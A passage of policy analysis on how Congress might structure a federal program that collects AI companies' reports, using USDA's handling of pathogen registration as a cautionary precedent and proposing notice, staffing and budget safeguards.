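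USDA used the same freedom poorly. APHIS divided its share of the work between its plant and animal services, with no official in charge of coordinating them. According to the USDA Office of Inspector General, officials did not believe any one person knew enough about both subjects. APHIS also failed to make sure that everyone who held the pathogens had registered.

Flexibility would be useful for AI because a secretary could respond within weeks to a shortage of engineers at BIS or to the study Congress may order on moving CAISI.

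But a later secretary could also sideline the collection of reports by assigning it to a small office with no engineers or to one that promotes AI exports. Companies would keep filing, so Congress might not notice for a year or more that nobody was reading the reports. A divided program would be especially vulnerable because the energy secretary could move the laboratory engineers to Genesis. BIS would still receive every report on time but would have much less help checking them.

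Congress could compromise by naming the secretary but requiring that official to act through a specific under secretary, as the House Science Committee's bill does for CAISI. It could let the secretary move the work after giving Congress 90 days' notice, including the reasons and the number of staff involved, but never to an office with promotional duties. The secretary could still leave the jobs unfilled, but a separate budget line and a yearly count of the staff who work on the reports would at least make that visible.
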